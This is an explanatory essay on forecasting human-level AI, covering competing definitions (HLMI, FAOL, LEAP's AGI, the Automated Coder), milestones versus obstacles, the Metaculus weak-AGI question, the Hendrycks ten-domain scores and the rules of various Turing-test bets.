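# Forecasting human-level AI from milestones and the time needed for each remaining obstacle

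## What counts as human-level AI, a milestone and an obstacle

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Researchers have been guessing for decades when it will arrive. In 1973 Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists, and almost all of them expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, according to a 2016 review of past forecasts that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder.

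Most forecasts of human-level AI come from asking someone what year it will arrive. The alternative is to name particular things AI cannot yet do, or tests it cannot yet pass, estimate a date for each, list the obstacles, and combine these into a date for human-level AI. The forecaster first has to define human-level AI, and forecasters have defined it in very different ways.

### Four definitions of the target

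Two of the definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task ...". Full automation of labour (FAOL) is achieved when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also concern feasibility, so machines that could do the work count even if no employer has adopted them.

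A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly polls experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. It is narrower in scope and much more specific about numbers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article sets a higher standard of skill, describing the target as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

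Unlike the others, the Automated Coder (AC) milestone covers a single occupation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The more technical definition in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires the AI, working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, to get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. The group forecasts AC because it expects automated coding to speed up AI research and so bring forward its version of human-level AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

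A hypothetical AI system runs in a data centre, and any firm can rent it. It beats the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of the tasks in every office occupation, including software engineering. It has no body, and it costs three times as much as the person it would replace.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | No | It costs more than people do, loses on some office tasks and cannot do physical ones |
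| FAOL | No | Office work fails on cost; electricians and surgeons keep their jobs outright |
| LEAP's AGI | Yes | 95% clears the 90% bar, three times the cost is under the ceiling, and physical work does not count |
| Automated Coder | Very probably | The company would lose more coding by giving up the AI than by losing its engineers |

(Strictly, LEAP's question resolves when more than half the panel agree that AGI exists, so there could be a lag while the panelists make up their minds.)

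Suppose the price then drops to half the human wage and an upgrade fixes the remaining 5% of office tasks. On a plain reading, the system still fails HLMI, because wiring a house is a task. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents think of physical manipulation when they read "occupation" and not when they read "task". Someone who reads the words that way would say the system now meets HLMI but not FAOL. Taken literally, HLMI is if anything harder to meet than FAOL, because a robot surgeon that beat human surgeons overall but tied one kind of knot worse could meet the FAOL standard for surgery while failing HLMI. Respondents nevertheless dated FAOL about seventy years later than HLMI, so a forecast date is of little use without the definition behind it.

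Muehlhauser had already treated such definitions as adjustable. His own required a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the cost of a human worker. Someone who cares about the job market might instead require 70% of occupations at the same cost as a human. Someone who worries about losing control of AI might pick only a few jobs, including AI research and computer security, and require 90th-percentile skill at any price. These choices can determine whether a system counts as human-level. A system that costs a hundred times as much as a worker would meet Muehlhauser's cost limit but exceed LEAP's by a factor of twenty.

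He also concluded that, wherever the threshold sits, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most occupations by the time it reaches human level at the last one. The phrase "human-level" tends to hide this, since a system that reaches the threshold may not resemble a person at all.

### Milestones

A milestone is an observable event, the first time an AI shows one specified capability or passes one specified test. A milestone question is about when that will happen, and its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether it has. ESPAI has 39 tasks of this sort. Other milestones are thresholds on a scale, such as time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. LEAP panelists have forecast when a model will complete software tasks of eight hours or more at 80% success.

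ESPAI respondents estimate when a task will become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count before anybody has performed it, so the milestone is not strictly observable and the forecast is harder to check.

What a milestone implies about human-level AI depends on the logical relation between them.

- A **necessary** milestone is one that human-level AI cannot exist without. It puts a ceiling on the forecast: anyone who gives the milestone a 30% chance by 2035 can give human-level AI at most 30% by 2035.
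- A **sufficient** milestone is one that only human-level AI could pass. The same 30% is now a floor.
- A **correlated** milestone sets no bound in either direction. Passing it makes human-level AI soon more likely than it looked before, by an amount that people can argue about.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. This milestone is necessary for HLMI, which requires machines to do *every* task better than people, including playing chess. A dedicated chess computer counts because the definition refers to machines in the plural. The milestone was far from sufficient, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. Because Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine, its win gave little reason to think that machines would soon outperform people at the many remaining tasks.

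The ESPAI laundry milestone is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". FAOL requires this because shop work is an occupation, and HLMI requires it too, but LEAP's AGI and the Automated Coder do not. Robots are now fairly close to the milestone. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports, from the company's figures, that the American company Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 unfamiliar homes this autumn, where it folded 1,860 garments and needed no remote operator for 99.8% of the working time. That is good evidence of reliability, but the milestone also requires speed, and in August some robots still took minutes to fold a single garment, according to *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The same article explains that folding is weaker evidence of general household skill than it looks, because a person can bring the clothes to the machine,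 so it doesn't have to move around furniture, pets and children.

The famous conjecture is the most interesting case. One ESPAI task is to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge had worked with the company's model Claude, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of machine-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checkers. (How much Alpöge contributed bears on whether this particular proof satisfies the ESPAI wording. Resolution criteria exist for exactly this kind of quarrel.)

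Such a proof is surely not necessary for human-level AI. Human mathematicians had failed at the problem for more than a century and a half, so a machine could match them perfectly and still fail. It may not be sufficient either. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but a warning sign implies only correlation. Williams counters that the skill may not carry far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

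The disagreement is over the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a proof like this is if human-level AI is near than if it is not. Suppose a forecaster gave even odds to human-level AI within ten years, and thought a proof like this by 2026 was twice as likely if human-level AI would arrive in that time as if it wouldn't. Bayes' rule then raises her probability from 50% to 67%. If she thinks a brilliant AI specialized in mathematics would exist by now in either case, the ratio is near one and her probability should hardly change.

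Sufficient milestones are hard to find. In principle, automating the last remaining occupation would be one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last. The largest group of answers (91) fell under "Computer and Mathematical" jobs, where AI has since made some of its fastest gains.

### Obstacles

An obstacle is an ability that AI lacks and must gain before human-level AI can exist. A milestone is a public event with a date and rules for recognising it. Nobody directly observes an obstacle being overcome. People infer that an obstacle exists from a pattern of failures, which they can misinterpret.

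For folding laundry, the obstacle is handling things that crumple and change shape, and the milestone is folding at shop speed. The two do not match one to one, because folding at shop speed also takes good eyesight and quick hands, and a robot that had mastered soft materials in general could probably also make beds.

In 2016, Muehlhauser illustrated the reasoning with a forecaster who thinks human-level AI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a merger of logical with statistical methods, sees no solution to any of them, and concludes that it must be at least twenty years off. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 write-up, Daniel Kokotajlo lists two candidate obstacles, continual learning (going on learning from experience after training) and data efficiency (learning from about as few examples as a person needs). Kokotajlo doubts that either must be solved before AI can automate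 AI research. Pooling lessons from many working copies of an AI might make up for poor data efficiency, and large stores of files plus regular retraining might substitute for continual learning. If so, AI could pass the Automated Coder milestone without overcoming either obstacle. A listed obstacle is a hypothesis about what AI needs, and engineers may find a way around it.

Forecasters can make an obstacle observable by asking whether experts still consider it one. LEAP panelists have forecast what share of the panel's experts will agree, by the end of 2030, that each item on a list is a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. That question has a date and a definite answer, but the answer is a fact about expert opinion. Experts could stop worrying about a limitation before AI systems overcome it, or well after.

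### Reading a date as a distribution

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years rather than giving a single year. They usually report the chance that the event will have happened *by* each date. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 90% by the end of 2060.

Her median date is 2034. This does not mean that she expects the event in 2034, a year to which she probably gives only a few per cent. It means that she thinks before and after equally likely. Her 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2060, with a 10% chance that the event comes sooner and 10% that it comes later or never. The interval is lopsided: 40% of her probability sits in the six years before the median and another 40% in the twenty-six years after it. That shape is normal, since an event cannot arrive earlier than today and can always take longer.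 Eli Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder in December 2025 was more lopsided still, with 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. (Lifland has since brought the median forward.)

Forecasts may also be conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asks panelists for the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, then asks for dates assuming that it does. If the forecaster above had given her dates on that assumption and put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, her unconditional probability of AGI by 2034 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Her unconditional median would fall some years later, when her conditional probability reaches 62.5%. ESPAI asks about HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project now assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it.

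### Why split the event up

A forecast of human-level AI can't be checked until human-level AI has arrived or clearly failed to, which is too late for planning. Splitting the forecast into parts helps because the parts can be checked sooner. The AI Futures Project writes down a detailed path to the target, waits a while, checks whether events are following it and how fast, and then shifts the remaining dates to match. Splitting also lets critics dispute specific parts. Muehlhauser complained that virtually no forecaster of human-level AI had set out enough reasoning for someone else to identify the number they disagreed with. But when he seemed to change someone's mind in conversation about one piece of their model, their overall date rarely moved. He suspected that the date had never depended on the pieces, perhaps in his own case too.

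## Choosing milestones that track general ability

Splitting a forecast into milestones helps only if the milestones have something to do with general ability, and several famous ones turned out to have very little. In 2023 the software engineer Steve Newman, who was working towards his own estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, tried to work out what had gone wrong with them. In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts is his blog) he concluded that a good milestone should:

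- be clearly defined and easy to evaluate;
- indicate real impact on the economy and society;
- bear directly on the thing of interest, and not on a proxy, an easily measured task that stands in for it;
- have no "degenerate solutions", meaning ways to satisfy the wording without the ability behind it.

### Milestones that failed

It is hard to define a milestone clearly enough that people will agree on when it has been reached. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, or 99% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to its task. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced the same day that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated, meaning that scores were now too high to separate better systems from worse, according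 to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. If a forecasting question had asked when an AI would first score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness, it would have had two defensible answers.

Chess failed on impact. Deep Blue's win mattered to chess players, and the economy carried on as before.

But milestones with real impact have their own problem, and Newman found no good solution to it. He liked the idea of measuring the percentage of open requests on public software projects that an AI could resolve. If a project has 1,000 open requests and a new AI can handle 600 of them, people will use it to resolve those 600. The next measurement will then cover the 400 it can't handle, plus any new requests, so the score stays near zero however good AI becomes. A friend of Newman's suggested counting the closed requests that AI had resolved without help. This works better,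 but the results come late and can't be used to assess a particular new system.

Newman's example of a proxy is the bar exam. GPT-4 passed it in 2023 but lacked long-term memory, reliable extended reasoning and a tendency to stick to known facts, all of which a practising lawyer needs. His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. It would have met the milestone "the first published book by an AI", even though it was 120 pages of near-nonsense published only because a computer wrote it. Newman's later milestones guard against this. His milestone for scientific discoveries excludes any result that is publishable only because of its author, and he would wait for several results across different fields before drawing strong conclusions.

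Newman tested about ten candidates of his own and thought that only two met every requirement: acing the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a random house. It is odd that the Putnam qualified, since it is an exam with almost no economic effect. Three years later, Williams reported that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it could presumably do well on the Putnam, and robots have folded clothes in unfamiliar homes. People still disagree about how close AI is to human level.

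A more direct approach is to measure how well AI does actual jobs instead of relying on stand-ins. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which AI must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is the share it can do acceptably. Muehlhauser's definition, which uses 95% of the occupations on a government list, has the same form. Newman's nearest equivalent is the displacement of workers in a specific job, such as Google engineers at a given grade. He worries that regulation and inertia will delay displacement, that a rash employer might replace people before the AI is ready, and that job descriptions will shift towards whatever AI can't yet do. Nilsson's test avoids the first two worries because it measures ability rather than adoption. Fixing the list of jobs in advance, as LEAP does with its 2025 standards, addresses the third. The drawback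 is that somebody has to test the AI on hundreds of jobs.

### Why a machine can pass without the ability

A bar exam works on people because those who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). The exam can therefore leave out most of the job. Examiners never check whether a candidate can remember a client from one week to the next, because practically everyone who can pass the exam can also do that. A machine's abilities may not go together in this way. GPT-4 could reach the right answers by drawing on a vast amount of memorised text, which no human candidate can do.

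Many proxies rest on the idea that some problems are "AI-complete", which Anthony Cohn explains in a chapter for the OECD. An AI-complete problem is at least as hard as AI in general, so a machine that solved it could solve any other AI problem too. Solving one would be a perfect sufficient milestone, if anyone could show that a given problem was AI-complete. People once thought chess was, because every known chess player had general intelligence, but those players were all human. Programmers later built strong chess programs without general intelligence, using a mechanical search through possible moves and some rules for scoring positions.

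Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* adds that people often can't see what a proxy leaves out until a machine has passed it. Its example is driverless cars. Developers can't learn how a car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and the car won't cover enough miles to meet fire crews until it can cope with rubbish. One drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. On this view, people who move the goalposts after each success aren't necessarily cheating, because they learned from the success that the goal was incomplete.

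In 2023 Newman used this argument to support a forecast of decades. He said the tasks AI was then mastering were ones you could give a new employee in their first five minutes, because they required no background knowledge of a particular workplace and no cycle of drafting and revision. That description is now badly out of date. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and these involve a great deal of revision. The general point about proxies still holds, but forecasters can too easily use it to explain away any success after the event. Writing the milestone down beforehand gives some protection against this. A forecaster who would dismiss a pass anyway should say so before it happens, and probably choose a different milestone.

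### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Requiring one system to pass several unrelated tests helps guard against narrow tricks. The best-known attempt at this is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question that about 1,800 people have answered on an online forecasting platform. It resolves when a single AI system can pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily.

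The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. Metaculus's administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked the chatbots trick questions about language, and they took this into account when interpreting the criterion. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a short post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this would be the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent.

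Those trick questions were Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun whose meaning can only be worked out with common sense. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the piano. If "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" refers to the door. Winograd schemas also have a separate test, in which the system must get at least 90% right on a robust set.

The mathematics test is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system must reach the 75th percentile of human students, which was a score of 600 in 2016, working only from images of the pages. Its training data may include other mathematics problems but must contain fewer than ten SAT exams.

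The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player explores an underground maze. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. The system must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, seeing only the screen and using the standard controls.

The rules also require a single unified system, not a bundle of specialised programs behind a common front end. The system should therefore be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report aloud on its progress while it plays a game.

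In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. So the post that expected the Turing test to come last was apparently wrong, although that depends on whether GPT-4.5 faced judges as probing as the Loebner rules imply.

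Mollick's tally seems about right as a description of what AI can do, but it doesn't follow the rules because three different models passed the three tests. This probably matters little, since a leading model of 2026 should beat GPT-3 and GPT-4 at the tests they passed. The limit on SAT exams is a bigger problem, because developers train models on much of the public internet and nobody outside the company can easily confirm that the training data included fewer than ten exams.

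The question was still open in mid-2026 most likely because of *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 showed surprising range with language and DeepMind's Agent57 did the same with Atari games, but the rules require a single system. The game probably no longer marks a real inability. GPT-6 Astra beat human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it keeping compact notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans as it played. A system that can do this in environments it has never seen might well manage a forty-year-old maze game. Perhaps nobody has had much reason to pay for an attempt under Metaculus's exact conditions.

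The forecasts fit that reading. In 2025 the median date was April 2027. By June 2026 the Metaculus median had slipped fourteen months to June 2028, even though AI was improving very quickly. Later in 2026, with the question still unresolved, the median had come back to September 2027. A slip like that is hard to interpret as news about AI. Forecasters seem to be predicting when somebody will complete the checklist, so anyone who cites the median as a date for "weak AGI" is misreading it.

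### The harder question

Metaculus has a companion question about the first "general AI system", without the "weakly". It requires only that *some* humans can complete each test, so the tests can be much harder. There are again four:

- The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, one in which the judges are trying to unmask the machine. Participants can send text, images and audio files. (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the wording.)
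- It must have general robotic abilities, such as being able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car.
- It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions across many academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It must solve at least 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

The last three come from a summary on the Longterm Wiki. A unity clause applies here too. In the version Matuschak quotes, the system should, for example, be able to identify objects while it assembles the model car.

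MMLU and APPS have the same weakness as the bar exam, since each question comes with everything needed to answer it and the marking is automatic. The question therefore relies mostly on the Turing test and the model Ferrari assembly task to measure general ability. The Ferrari task makes it stricter than LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical tasks. When the Metaculus median for the easier question was September 2027, the median for all four tests together was November 2030.

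### Scoring a whole profile

A question that requires an AI to pass all four tests gives no credit for passing three, so it can stay open for years while AI improves. The answer also depends heavily on which four tests the question's author chose. An expert whom Information Age interviewed about GPT-6 Astra thought that the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". The alternative is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and score an AI on each.

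*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of skills from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests, divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. The paper adapts this theory into ten domains worth ten points each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

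| Domain | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
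| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 scored seven, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

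Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but instead of setting fixed questions, they leave people to grade an AI with the best tests available at the time. This helps with the proxy problem, because a company can't just train its model on the answers, but it also makes the score harder to check. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people might give the same AI different scores and that readers will have to decide which grader they find reasonable. A milestone question about the first AI to reach 90% would therefore need to name the grader.

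The scores are also old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, although newer models had been released. The 2025 paper predicted that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. When Brockman claimed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, Marcus, one of the paper's authors, was still unconvinced. He called success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. A new set of ten scores would have been more useful than his expectation.

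### What an average hides

GPT-5's total score of 57% doesn't show that it scored zero for storing new memories. A system that is good at everything could get about the same total as one that is perfect at everything except storing memories, where it scores 1%.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten domains | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
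| 100% in nine, 1% in memory storage | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |

Two systems can have the same ordinary average across ten tests even if one scores evenly and the other does very badly on one test. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single very low score lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary average. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, falls even further.

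All of these belong to the family of generalised means. For scores s₁ to s₁₀ and an exponent p, the generalised mean is ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p). Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average and p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one.

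Fourati applied this family to the published profiles. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58% on these figures, a point higher than the total in the table above. Its geometric mean is 16%, and its harmonic mean rounds to zero. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1. It gives a score of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The principle is sound, but the 16% is not very meaningful. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the same profile would score about 39%, and with a floor of one trillionth, about 4%. No one measured GPT-5's memory precisely enough to say which floor is right. The 24% is somewhat arbitrary for the same reason.

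Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the roughly 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning benchmark. But forecasters on Metaculus now expect the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%, so a measure's agreement with that benchmark in 2025 was a poor guide to how far AI was from general intelligence.

Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to around 55%. If a system is held back by its weakest ability, improving that ability could bring human-level AI much closer while barely changing the ordinary average, and a forecaster who extrapolated that average would miss the progress.

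Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this in the original paper. They warn that an AI scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest component, and they call their equal weights one reasonable choice among many. But the same averaging happens within each domain, where it is harder to notice. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% when Fourati uses a weighted geometric mean, because the model scored zero on adaptation.

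A zero like that matters only if engineers cannot work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a developer can paste an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model cannot learn it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. If Kokotajlo is right that stored files and retraining can make up for the missing ability, an AI could pass the Automated Coder milestone with a zero still on its profile.

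### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a different scale, the Levels of AGI, which rates systems on how capable and how general they are. The capability levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (at least the 90th), "virtuoso" (at least the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, sees the Hendrycks list as building on the DeepMind paper, which was vague about how wide a range of tasks an AGI must cover.

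DeepMind has since produced its own list of ten faculties, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Evaluators would give an AI a broad set of private tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and then calculate what percentage of them the AI beats.

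The two lists overlap a good deal but differ on tools. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how it does it, so they would test the whole product, including any built-in search or note-taking. An AI that kept good notes might then do well on memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues would call a contortion. Burnell and colleagues admit that testing with tools creates difficulties, since an AI that looks up a historical date has shown that it can search, not that it remembers. As a minimum safeguard, they would let the human participants use the same tools.

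They describe a landmark system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. This avoids the averaging problem because it judges the system by its lowest score instead of combining the ten results into one number. But the standard is stricter than it sounds. Half of people are above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail. An AI could match an ordinary adult's mix of strengths and weaknesses and not qualify.

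So far the framework is a plan. Its three published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also accept that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real work. Without that evidence, a forecaster can't tell whether a low score reflects a weakness that will delay human-level AI for years or one that engineers will work around.

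## Tests in which a machine must pass for a human

Both of Metaculus's general-AI questions include a conversation test. The idea behind it comes from the "imitation game" that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In this game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often.

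Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine that fools people only 30% of the time is still fairly easy to identify, and *Who are you?* (2026) notes that these figures were a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the test's pass mark.

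In June 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human, and the organiser declared that it had passed the Turing test. Its programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its poor grammar and patchy knowledge. According to *No, the Turing test has not been passed* (2014), Goostman relied on the same tricks as ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Goostman repeated the judge's statements with a few words swapped, reacted to keywords and otherwise stayed vague.

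### The rules people bet on

Turing didn't say whether the judges should be experts or how hard the human players should try. Anyone who wants to bet on the test has to settle these questions first.

The Loebner Prize, launched in 1990, offered a silver medal to a program that could fool half the judges. No program had won it when the contest ended in 2019. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) argued after the first contest that it had no clear purpose and was inappropriate for the technology of the day. This criticism holds up well. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* judged that even Mitsuku, which won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, was nowhere near silver.

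In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules, which are much more demanding than the Loebner Prize's. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has the most demanding conditions. "Informed" means that every judge and every human participant has expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. The test is adversarial on the human participants' side too, since they must make a real effort to show that they are human.

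| Test | Questioning | Judges | Human participants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | 5 minutes | Average people | Not specified | Judges right at most 70% of the time |
| Loebner silver | 25 minutes for each judge, shared between one program and one person | Four | Four | Fool half the judges |
| Kurzweil–Kapor | 2 hours for each judge with each candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | Three strangers to the judges, who may invent life stories | Two of three judges call it human, and its median rank at least equals that of two of the three people |
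| Metaculus's long test | At least 2 hours | Experts on AI's failures | Experts on AI's failures | Half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the people |

Under the Loebner rules, a program needs the votes of two out of four judges to win a silver medal. A perfect imitator would win each vote half the time, because the judge could only guess, so its chance of a medal is 11 in 16, or 69%. A weak program that fools each judge 30% of the time would still have a 35% chance. One medal therefore proves little, which is why the word "reliably" matters so much in Metaculus's weakly general AI question.

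Metaculus sets a lenient pass mark for the long test, so all the difficulty lies in the test's conditions. With five human participants, the machine passes if at least half the judges pick one of the humans as the likeliest impostor. Judges guessing at random would pick the machine one time in six, and the machine can pass even if judges pick it three times as often as that.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a stricter test of this kind to define AGI. Half the judges had to rate the machine more human than at least a third of the human participants, and the machine competed against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts.

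### What makes a test harder

Extra time should help the judges, though less than people expect. The LessWrong post on the Loebner Prize reported that two minutes on the online game Human or Not was typically enough for an unpractised judge to tell a person from a bot. But *Who are you?* reports that the game's more than 1.5 million players were right in only 60% of their games against bots. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people compared real online group discussions with AI-written ones, found that a conversation's length had no significant overall effect. Those judges could only read, however, and extra time is more useful to a judge who can ask questions.

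The judge's questions matter more. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* opened a 2025 game with "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" One player answered eight and stuck to it when challenged. The other answered nine and sounded puzzled at being asked again. Those two questions were enough for the commenter to identify the human, because models at the time were known to be bad at counting. That trick will have stopped working on newer models, so an expert judge needs to know what current models get wrong.

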